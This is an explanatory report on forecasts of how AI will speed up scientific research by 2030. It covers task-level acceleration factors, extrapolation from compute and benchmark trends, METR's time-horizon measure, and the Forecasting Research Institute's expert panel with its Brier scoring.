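# Forecasting how AI will change scientific research by 2030: methods, bottlenecks and the pace of discovery

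## What AI does in research and how the pace of discovery is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that have usually required human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, reasoning or writing. Scientists have used it for decades. *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) traces the practice to programs such as DENDRAL, begun in 1965, which applied chemists' rules of thumb to laboratory measurements to work out the structure of molecules. The recent change came with large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write code and summarise papers in almost any field. OpenAI released the best known of them, ChatGPT, in late 2022.

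Forecasters are trying to estimate how much faster science will move as AI systems improve, and most of them focus on 2030. Their estimates are hard to compare because "faster" can refer to an afternoon's work, a six-year project or a whole field's progress.

### A research project in nine tasks

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a biomedical project into nine tasks, which usually come in this order:

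1. Knowledge synthesis: finding, judging and combining what others have already published.
2. Idea and hypothesis generation: choosing a problem and framing an explanation that a test could refute.
3. Experiment design: selecting methods, writing the protocol and planning how to collect data.
4. Ethics approval and permits: getting permission from review boards and regulators.
5. Experiment execution: preparing materials, running the procedure, fixing what goes wrong and maintaining the equipment.
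6. Data analysis: cleaning the measurements and testing them statistically.
7. Results interpretation: working out what the findings mean for the hypothesis and for earlier work.
8. Manuscript preparation: writing the paper, with its figures, references and shareable data.
9. Publication: submitting to a journal, answering the reviewers and revising.

Only experiment execution is physical. The other eight tasks are desk work, so software can in principle take part in all of them. Projects also return to earlier tasks, since a reviewer's objection can send a team back to experiment design and a surprising result can require a new hypothesis. The balance of tasks differs in other fields. A project in pure mathematics has no laboratory stage, while a clinical trial consists largely of treating and following patients.

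Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers to reconstruct how time was spent on a project that each had led to publication in a prominent journal. The projects took 72 months on average, and desk work accounted for 52 of those months, or 73%. Running experiments, getting published and analysing data took longest. These figures are best read as an illustration, because the sample is very small and papers in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity* probably take longer than most.

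The 73% also needs some care because much of the "desk work" is waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies in which ethics approval took between 50 and 138 days on average, and preprints (drafts posted publicly before a journal accepts them) took an average of 199 days to appear in a journal. In one study peer review lasted 17 weeks, although other work suggests that a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Software that wrote a perfect review in a minute would save those six hours, but most of the 17 weeks would remain unless journals also changed how they find reviewers and pass papers around.

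### Three kinds of AI in science

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, distinguishes models that use scientific data to make predictions, systems that assist scientists, and autonomous systems that pursue discoveries with little human guidance.

Specialised prediction models learn one kind of scientific task from data about that task. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Shape largely determines what a protein does and which drugs will bind to it. According to *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), laboratory methods could take months or years to establish one structure, and AlphaFold cut that to minutes. Its developers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Manyika, a senior executive at Google, says more than 3.3 million scientists have used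 them.

AlphaFold matters for forecasting because it lets computation do some of the laboratory work of determining protein structures, though not all of it. Malaria researchers wanted the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito, but the leading experimental methods had failed to determine it. They obtained the structure by combining AlphaFold's prediction with further experiments, and they still had to design a vaccine afterwards.

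Assistants are LLM-based systems that respond to requests in ordinary language. A researcher might ask ChatGPT or Google's NotebookLM to summarise forty papers, repair a script or criticise a draft. Assistants can handle a far wider range of tasks than AlphaFold, but the researcher sets each task and judges each answer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output.

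Prediction models and assistants overlap little and mostly complement each other. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists use LLMs for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and domain-specific data.

An agent is an LLM-based system that is given a goal and a set of tools and then carries out many steps on its own. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the system breaks the goal into parts, runs several processes at once, checks its work for errors, and uses databases or writes code that can operate a robot. Co-Scientist, one of the company's agents, produces hypotheses over repeated rounds in which some of its component programs propose explanations while others criticise and rank them. In 2024, the microbiologist José Penadés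 used it to investigate how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, a problem that a team at Imperial College London had worked on for most of a decade. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, and the top-ranked one matched the team's unpublished answer.

The story comes from the company that builds the agent, and it is easy to read too much into it. Co-Scientist supplied a hypothesis, but the team had also spent years showing that the hypothesis was true, which still requires people to grow bacteria.

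Some agents control laboratory equipment. ChemAgents, a robotic chemist, can read the literature, design an experiment, run it and use the result to plan the next one. Its developers used data from 100 automated experiments to optimise a new catalyst. Jedlička puts such laboratories in a separate category, and also notes that the line between assistants and agents has blurred, since products that people call assistants now run long chains of searches unsupervised. A forecaster mainly needs to know how many of the nine tasks a system can complete before a person has to step in.

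### Compute, benchmarks and formal proof

AI forecasts rely heavily on "compute", the amount of computation a system uses. Developers use training compute to build a model, running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference compute is used each time someone runs the finished model. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference compute to be roughly comparable to its training compute.

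Inference matters more than it used to because newer models work through hard problems at length, trying and revising approaches before answering. An agent may do this many times during a project, so research can be expensive even if the model costs very little to use for a single question.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known scoring, which lets researchers compare AI systems over time. If scores have risen steadily, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend, assuming it will continue unless there is a specific reason for it to break. The reliability of such a forecast depends on how closely the benchmark matches the work researchers do. In Stanford HAI's results for 2025, the best models outscored human experts on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but leading models of the same generation scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which requires a system to reproduce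 entire astrophysics papers. A forecaster who looked only at ChemBench would have badly overrated these models as researchers.

Scientists must validate a result, or check that it is true, however it was produced, and the effort this takes varies enormously between fields. Mathematicians have traditionally written proofs in prose for other mathematicians to check. A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, so a computer can verify every step. An AI system can therefore propose a proof and have it checked conclusively without waiting for a human referee. Biology has no counterpart to Lean. A predicted protein function still has to pass a test in a living system, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* for *Scientific American*.

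### Four meanings of "faster science"

The simplest claim a forecast can make is about how long one task takes. The usual measure is the acceleration factor, which is the old duration divided by the duration with AI. PaperQA2, an AI system that searches and synthesises scientific literature, wrote a Wikipedia-style article in about 8 minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues convert this into a factor of roughly 75 to 300. The fourfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the human baseline, and many other published factors also rely on uncertain baselines.

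A forecast may instead concern the length of a project, from first idea to published result. A large speedup on a single task can have almost no effect on this length. A team that cuts a four-week literature review to one working day speeds up that task twentyfold but shortens a six-year project by only about a month. Hebenstreit and colleagues account for this in their model by separating out "non-compressible" time, such as the time cells take to grow, to which no acceleration factor applies.

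Throughput is the number of results a laboratory or field produces per unit of time, and it can rise even if each result takes as long as before. For example, a laboratory might test compounds on liver cells that take six weeks to respond. If it buys a robot and runs ten tests at once instead of one, its throughput rises tenfold, but each test still takes six weeks.

If the team always meant to try ten compounds and would have tried them one at a time, it finishes in six weeks instead of sixty. But if each result determines which compound to try next, the nine extra places help little and the project takes about as long as before.

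Reported speedups often reflect higher throughput rather than faster individual experiments. In one experiment that Hebenstreit and colleagues review, a mobile robot handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Each experiment would have taken about half a day by hand, which gives a reported speedup of around 40. But 688 experiments in groups of 16 make 43 batches, and eight days of continuous running leave about four and a half hours per batch if the batches run one after another, which is not dramatically quicker than half a day. Most of the gain came from handling 16 samples at once and working through the night.

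In the last sense, the one most people care about, the pace of discovery is how quickly a field gains new, reliable and useful knowledge. In the liver example, if the ten compounds are near copies of one another, the laboratory learns little more from ten results than it would have from one. Counting papers does not measure the value of what a field learns either. Stanford HAI found about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, some 26% more than the year before, but warned that the quantity of such papers is not the same as the quality of the discoveries. Their value depends on whether the results hold up and whether other researchers can check, understand and build on them. Valuable discoveries may also get harder to make over time, if the economists who think research productivity is falling are right.

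People confuse these meanings. In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, and the reason they gave most often was that research tasks would be finished sooner. But finishing tasks sooner speeds up discovery only if nothing else in the process is the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole.

### Why 2030, and where AI stood at the end of 2026

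The choice of 2030 has more to do with the economics of AI than with science. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that investment, chips, data and electrical power could all feasibly keep growing at recent rates until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models of 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that spending on compute and research cannot keep rising at this pace much beyond 2030. Either AI will by then be able to sustain or accelerate its own progress, or progress will slow. Forecasters therefore have some justification for extending current trends to 2030, but much less for extending them to 2035.

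AI's abilities can change a lot even within five years. Epoch AI's report cited autonomously proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement. By June 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model had settled a long-standing geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and more mathematical results followed that autumn.

At the end of 2026, AI had gone furthest in mathematics, where reasoning alone can produce a result and a computer can often check it. Drug discovery and experimental biology had not sped up nearly as much. Nearly half of the 637 scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues used AI every day, although the survey recruited through online panels and may have attracted keen users. About 44% of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as running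 experiments and collecting data. Automated laboratories could handle some chemistry, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that work with animals remained much harder to automate.

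## Forecasting capabilities from compute and benchmark trends

*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025, is the main example of forecasting AI's scientific abilities from measured trends. It argues that investment buys compute, more compute raises benchmark scores, high scores show that AI can do useful tasks, and doing those tasks speeds up research. The evidence for the first steps is good, but there is much less evidence for the last one.

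### From investment to research

The cost of training a leading model has been rising two- to threefold a year. If this continues, the clusters of chips that train the largest models will cost over $100 billion by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of a longer report. AI companies' revenues were growing about as fast and, if that continued, would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to justify the expense. Spending plans in 2025 supported the trend until about 2028.

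After that the argument becomes somewhat circular. Investors will pay for more compute only if AI keeps improving, and Epoch AI expects AI to keep improving largely because developers will have more compute. One disappointing generation of models could therefore reduce investment in compute, which would slow later progress.

Five more years of four- to fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by between 1,024 and 3,125, so Epoch AI's thousandfold forecast is at the low end. The largest training runs of 2030 would then take about 10^29 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that many. Extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately.

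The link between compute and benchmark scores is weaker. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, training compute accounts for about 45% of the variation between models' scores. The rest presumably comes from differences in data, design and training methods. Epoch AI claims only that more compute usually brings further improvement once models have begun to improve at a task. While models score no better than chance, it is hard to tell how much compute they would need to start improving.

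Epoch AI forecast future scores by plotting the best scores against the date and extending the curve. The thousandfold growth in compute is a reason to believe that the curve will continue, but it is not an input to the calculation. If compute growth halved, a forecaster would have to adjust the forecast dates by hand.

Epoch AI had no curve to extrapolate for the last two links. It looked at what each benchmark tests, judged which research tasks a model that passed it could do, and estimated how much this would help researchers.

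### Extending an S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a straight line fitted to rising scores will eventually predict impossible values. Epoch AI instead fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again when only the hardest questions remain.

The curve becomes a straight line if each score is converted into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

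ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − m)

Here s is the score as a fraction, t is the date, m is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k is the speed of progress.

Suppose the best model scores 30% one year and 70% the next. The log-odds are ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 in the first year and ln(0.70/0.30) = +0.85 in the second, a rise of about 1.69 in a year. A score of 95% corresponds to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which is 2.10 higher than the second year's value. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, as they do on a logistic curve, the score will reach 95% in another 1.24 years, or about 15 months. A straight line through the same two scores would reach 95% in seven and a half months. The logistic curve takes about another year to go from 95% to 99%.

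Before fitting its curves, Epoch AI kept only the scores of models that were plausibly the best available when they came out. It then rescaled the scores so that zero means random guessing and one means a perfect score. For example, on a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 70% becomes 0.6. Errors in a test's answer key can make a perfect score unattainable. RE-Bench has no natural maximum, so Epoch AI had to choose one.

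Small differences in the scores can change the forecast considerably. If the second score in the example were 60% instead of 70%, reaching 95% would take about two more years, not 15 months. The problem is much worse early in the curve, when scores are low. If scores on a benchmark rose from 1% to 2% in a year, they would reach 95% almost ten years later, but if they rose to 3% instead, they would get there in under six. Epoch AI therefore notes that the method works best once scores have reached the middle of the range. It also warns that the true uncertainty is wider than the 90% bands on its charts, which reflect only how well the curve fits past scores.

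### Forecasts for four fields

Epoch AI applied the method to software engineering, mathematics and molecular biology, and made a less formal forecast for weather prediction.

| Field | Benchmark or measure | Forecast in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified: real faults in published programs, with automatic tests of the repair | Solved in 2026 |
| Software | RE-Bench: AI research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours | Solved in 2027 |
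| Mathematics | FrontierMath: problems of up to expert level with short, checkable answers | Solved as early as 2027 |
| Molecular biology | PoseBusters: predicting how a small molecule fits against a protein | Solved within the next few years |
| Molecular biology | ProtocolQA: questions about laboratory protocols, without multiple-choice answers | Solved by 2030, with large uncertainty |
| Weather | Accuracy compared with conventional simulations | Better forecasts of rare events, with no date |

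Epoch AI expected that by 2030 AI would fix software faults, add features and write complex scientific programs from a description in ordinary language. The main doubt was about supervision. If experienced engineers still have to examine the code whenever an agent goes wrong, their time will limit how much the agents can do.

Mathematicians told FrontierMath's developers that a system able to solve the benchmark could verify calculations, test conjectures and handle routine technical work. Epoch AI's picture of mathematics in 2030 includes these uses, as well as AI helping to turn proof sketches into formal proofs. Epoch AI called it only plausible that AI would prove substantial new results by itself before 2030. The mathematician Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years.

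Epoch AI forecast that AI would help biology researchers search the literature, troubleshoot protocols and predict how molecules interact, reducing the laboratory hours needed to investigate a drug target. It expected the problem of predicting whether two arbitrary proteins will bind to take longer to solve. It also expected few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, since trials and approval typically last eight years.

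In weather prediction, AI models already beat conventional simulations by 10 to 30% on variables such as temperature, wind and rainfall. Epoch AI expected the next gains to come from forecasting rare events such as hurricanes and from better calibration, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Much of this progress would depend on new data, and sometimes on permission to install the instruments that collect it.

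Epoch AI was almost certain that by 2030 researchers would have AI assistants comparable to the coding assistants of 2025. With less confidence, it predicted that these would raise productivity in non-experimental work by at least 10 to 20%. It based this estimate on studies of programmers, most of which found gains of 20% or more, although perhaps the most rigorous found a 20% slowdown. Epoch AI started from 20% and applied the estimate to the sciences, reasoning that years of further progress would make up for work that is harder to automate.

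Given the slowdown, calling this a minimum is optimistic. The summary is more cautious than the full report, predicting that the gain will come "eventually" without tying it to 2030. In both, the figure refers to productivity within tasks, not the length of projects.

### Where the method is weak

Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can grade, and such tasks tend to be tidier than real work. Nearly all SWE-bench Verified tasks require changes to only one or two files. FrontierMath answers are numbers or simple expressions, which a system can sometimes find by brute force without the reasoning that a proof would need. Epoch AI found no benchmark that properly covered a large open-ended project such as designing a new database.

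The gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness is easiest to see in biology. Scores on PoseBusters were rising steadily in 2025, but prediction methods did poorly on arbitrary pairs of real proteins. On another test, which used small molecules from outside the usual datasets, predictions of binding were hardly better than chance. If PoseBusters were solved, a drug company would therefore learn less from that result than the word "solved" suggests.

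Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI accepts that this distorts comparisons between models at a given time, but thinks it matters less for forecasts over several years, because models that solved earlier benchmarks did become more capable in practice. That argument is reasonable support for the direction of the trend but weaker support for particular dates, because inflated scores make the forecast dates earlier.

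A second limitation is that extrapolation requires an existing trend. In 2025, there was no systematic benchmark for proving substantial new theorems, and BixBench, which tests complete analyses of biological data, did not yet show a clear trend. Epoch AI could forecast progress only on tasks where models were already improving, so it described its forecasts as a baseline for what AI would be able to do.

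New algorithms can also change a trend. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced sudden jumps on several benchmarks in late 2024. Epoch AI argues that these jumps are still consistent with compute driving progress, because researchers had expected such methods to work once models were large enough, and because training them also takes a great deal of compute. Even if that is right, no trend curve predicted when the jumps would come. Epoch AI also named the automation of AI research as a key way progress could be faster than it projected.

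### METR's time horizons

Once models have nearly solved a benchmark, it can show little further progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, developed a measure that can keep rising, called the 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve. Epoch AI's curves relate scores to dates, whereas this one relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's original curve for a given model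 is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall when a task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂(t) equals α/β. In an invented example where α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and time is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2^7 minutes, or just over two hours. Requiring an 80% chance of success shortens it to about 26 minutes.

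The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff.

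Forecasters measure how quickly the horizon doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days, almost exactly the same as with the old set.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, used the trend that month to predict how long horizons would be at the end of 2026. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra predicted 24 in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that the forecast already felt much too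 conservative.

That estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The measure has no ceiling in theory, but it needs harder tasks, which people have to spend days completing.

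*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's response, published in November, added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that depend on judgement. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on a report by MIT Technology Review. Results on the open-ended tasks were much less impressive. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like choosing a research direction than program repair is.

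Statisticians have questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result suggests that the early part of the horizon chart exaggerates progress relative to the later part.

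The human times are uncertain too. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how these uncertainties affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At METR's long-run rate, that is equivalent to about eight months of progress, which is tolerable in a forecast for 2030 but large in an estimate of what a model can do today.

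A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike the work people want done. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR horizons, extrapolated using the Epoch Capabilities Index (described below), with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overshot both companies' figures by a factor of more than 110.

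Some gap is unsurprising, since METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work and has found that agents do worse on messy tasks. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by about two years and eight months at the long-run rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will lengthen.

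### The record at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can track progress after individual benchmarks become too easy. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, based on how each model scores on each test. A model that nearly solves an old test and solves a little of a new one helps link the two, so the scale can continue beyond the old test. Unlike METR's hours, however, the index's points have no meaning outside the scale, so a forecaster cannot tell from a score which research tasks a model could do.

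Epoch AI's forecast was most clearly too slow on autonomous proof. Epoch AI thought that AI might prove substantial results by itself at some point before 2030, but it more definitely expected a capable assistant. OpenAI's model settled Erdős's geometry problem within about nine months of the report's publication. That was within the forecast window, but the forecast had the order wrong, because autonomous results arrived before 2027, the earliest date it gave for solving FrontierMath. Because the method needs an existing trend, it could not have dated the most important development in the field.

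The software forecasts also look too conservative, or at best accurate. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified was about 70% in September 2025, and Epoch AI expected models to solve the benchmark in 2026. METR uses different tasks, but by January 2026 it was already struggling to find software tasks that the best models could not do, which fits that forecast. Models were expected to solve RE-Bench in 2027, and METR's task set includes some of its eight-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, which suggests that progress was ahead of the forecast, although this horizon measures success only half the time, well short of solving a benchmark.

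The deadlines for the PoseBusters and ProtocolQA predictions have not yet passed. The broader prediction for biology, that desk work would advance faster than experiments, has held up well so far. The shift in bottlenecks that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues is consistent with this prediction.

Part of the error may come from AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were accelerating the development of their successors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's models also improved about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR thought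 that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the change. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

If every leading developer sped up this much and kept up that pace, then by about the end of 2028 models would reach the level projected for the end of 2030 under the old trend. They would reach it in early 2030 at 1.3 times the old speed, and in the spring of 2028 at three times the old speed.

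## Forecasts from experts, superforecasters and scientists

Forecasters can use trend curves to predict when AI will be able to do a task only if AI models have already begun to do it. For anything else, such as how soon AI-discovered drugs will reach the market, they usually have to ask people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, does this through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, it has sent the same group of people five or six questions roughly once a month.

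### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. A total of 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI researchers and staff at well-known think tanks. It also recruited about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

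The panel's recruitment did not target biologists, chemists or physicists, so its forecasts about medicine and materials come mostly from people who know more about AI than about laboratory research.

People who agree to join such a panel may also differ from those who decline. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many take the risks of advanced AI very seriously, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. For employees of leading AI companies, the figures were 18% and 8%. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups and found that their main results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for traits that the institute recorded. If people who find AI exciting are more likely to fill in surveys about it, weighting won't correct for that.

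The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters half as much and members of the public $8, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Some panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, so the forecasts sometimes leave out the best-informed people.

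Each question comes with background data and a rule that states in advance what evidence will decide the answer. For a yes-or-no event, panellists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give low, central and high forecasts, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below.

The headline number is normally the median of the central forecasts, and two different ranges can accompany it. For AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2030, the median was 5%. The middle half of the experts gave central forecasts between 2.2% and 10%, a range that measures how much they disagreed. The median low and high forecasts, 2% and 10%, show how unsure a typical expert was. The two ranges happen to be close here. Across all the questions that allowed the comparison, disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation.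 Yes-or-no questions show only the disagreement.

### Mathematics, papers and drugs

The panel's second survey was about science. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered it between 18 August and 15 September 2025, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert forecasts were:

| Question | Starting level | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
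| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | None so far | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| "AI-engaged" papers in physics | 3% in 2022 | Not asked | 25% | Not asked |
| "AI-engaged" papers in materials science | 2% in 2022 | Not asked | 30% | Not asked |
| "AI-engaged" papers in medicine | 3% in 2022 | Not asked | 30% | Not asked |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs | 0% | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

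The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Experts disagreed widely about whether AI would contribute to solving any of the others by 2030. A quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. They also pointed to AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics replied that gifted teenagers can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a mathematician's whole career. One mathematician on the panel thought that current AI could apply existing methods but could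 not do deeply creative work.

The historical rate of solutions alone would give a much lower figure than 20%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, estimates that the seven problems have existed for about 100 years on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years implies about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six would be solved within five years. The median expert was therefore already allowing for a large effect from AI, but still underestimated it. In September 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported.

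The experts also expected slower progress than the trend curves implied. Epoch AI thought models might solve the FrontierMath benchmark as early as 2027. The median LEAP expert, asked a few months earlier, expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more.

The forecast for papers covers "AI-engaged" papers, defined as those whose abstracts contain at least one term from a list of AI keywords, so it measures how often scientists mention AI. Several panellists gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become too ordinary to mention, just as scientists now rarely write in an abstract that they used a computer. Others expected publishers' disclosure rules to push the figure up. A tenfold rise would show that AI had spread through these fields, but it would reveal little about whether scientists were making discoveries faster.

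For each forecast year, the drug question covers medicines approved since the start of the previous year. A drug counts as AI-discovered only if its development relied significantly on AI methods that were not available before 2023. The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are low mostly because clinical trials take so long. One expert reasoned that about 9% of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered and that trials and approval take about ten years, so slightly more than 9% of new drugs would be AI-discovered a decade later.

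The groups' forecasts diverged for 2040. The median superforecaster expected 45% of sales to come from AI-discovered drugs, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public, although superforecasters usually predict slightly less AI progress than experts do. A few very profitable drugs could change this share a lot. A high share would not by itself mean faster discovery, because companies could be using AI to find the same number of drugs as before.

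### Scoring a probability

The institute scores yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the Millennium question for 2030 resolves as "yes", the median expert's 20% will score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, Mayland's 40% will score 0.36, and a forecast of 50% will score 0.25. If it resolves as "no", they will score 0.04, 0.16 and 0.25.

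The squaring gives people a reason to report what they really believe. Suppose a panellist thinks the chance is q but reports p. The score the panellist should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. Prizes can weaken this incentive to forecast honestly. If only the top few forecasters win money, an extreme forecast may offer a better chance of winning than an honest one. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

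For quantities, the institute uses a score that penalises errors unevenly. For the low figure, for example, the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount. So panellists do best if they set that figure where they see a one-in-four chance of a lower result.

Scoring also depends on the resolution rule, as the Navier–Stokes result shows. LEAP's Millennium question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

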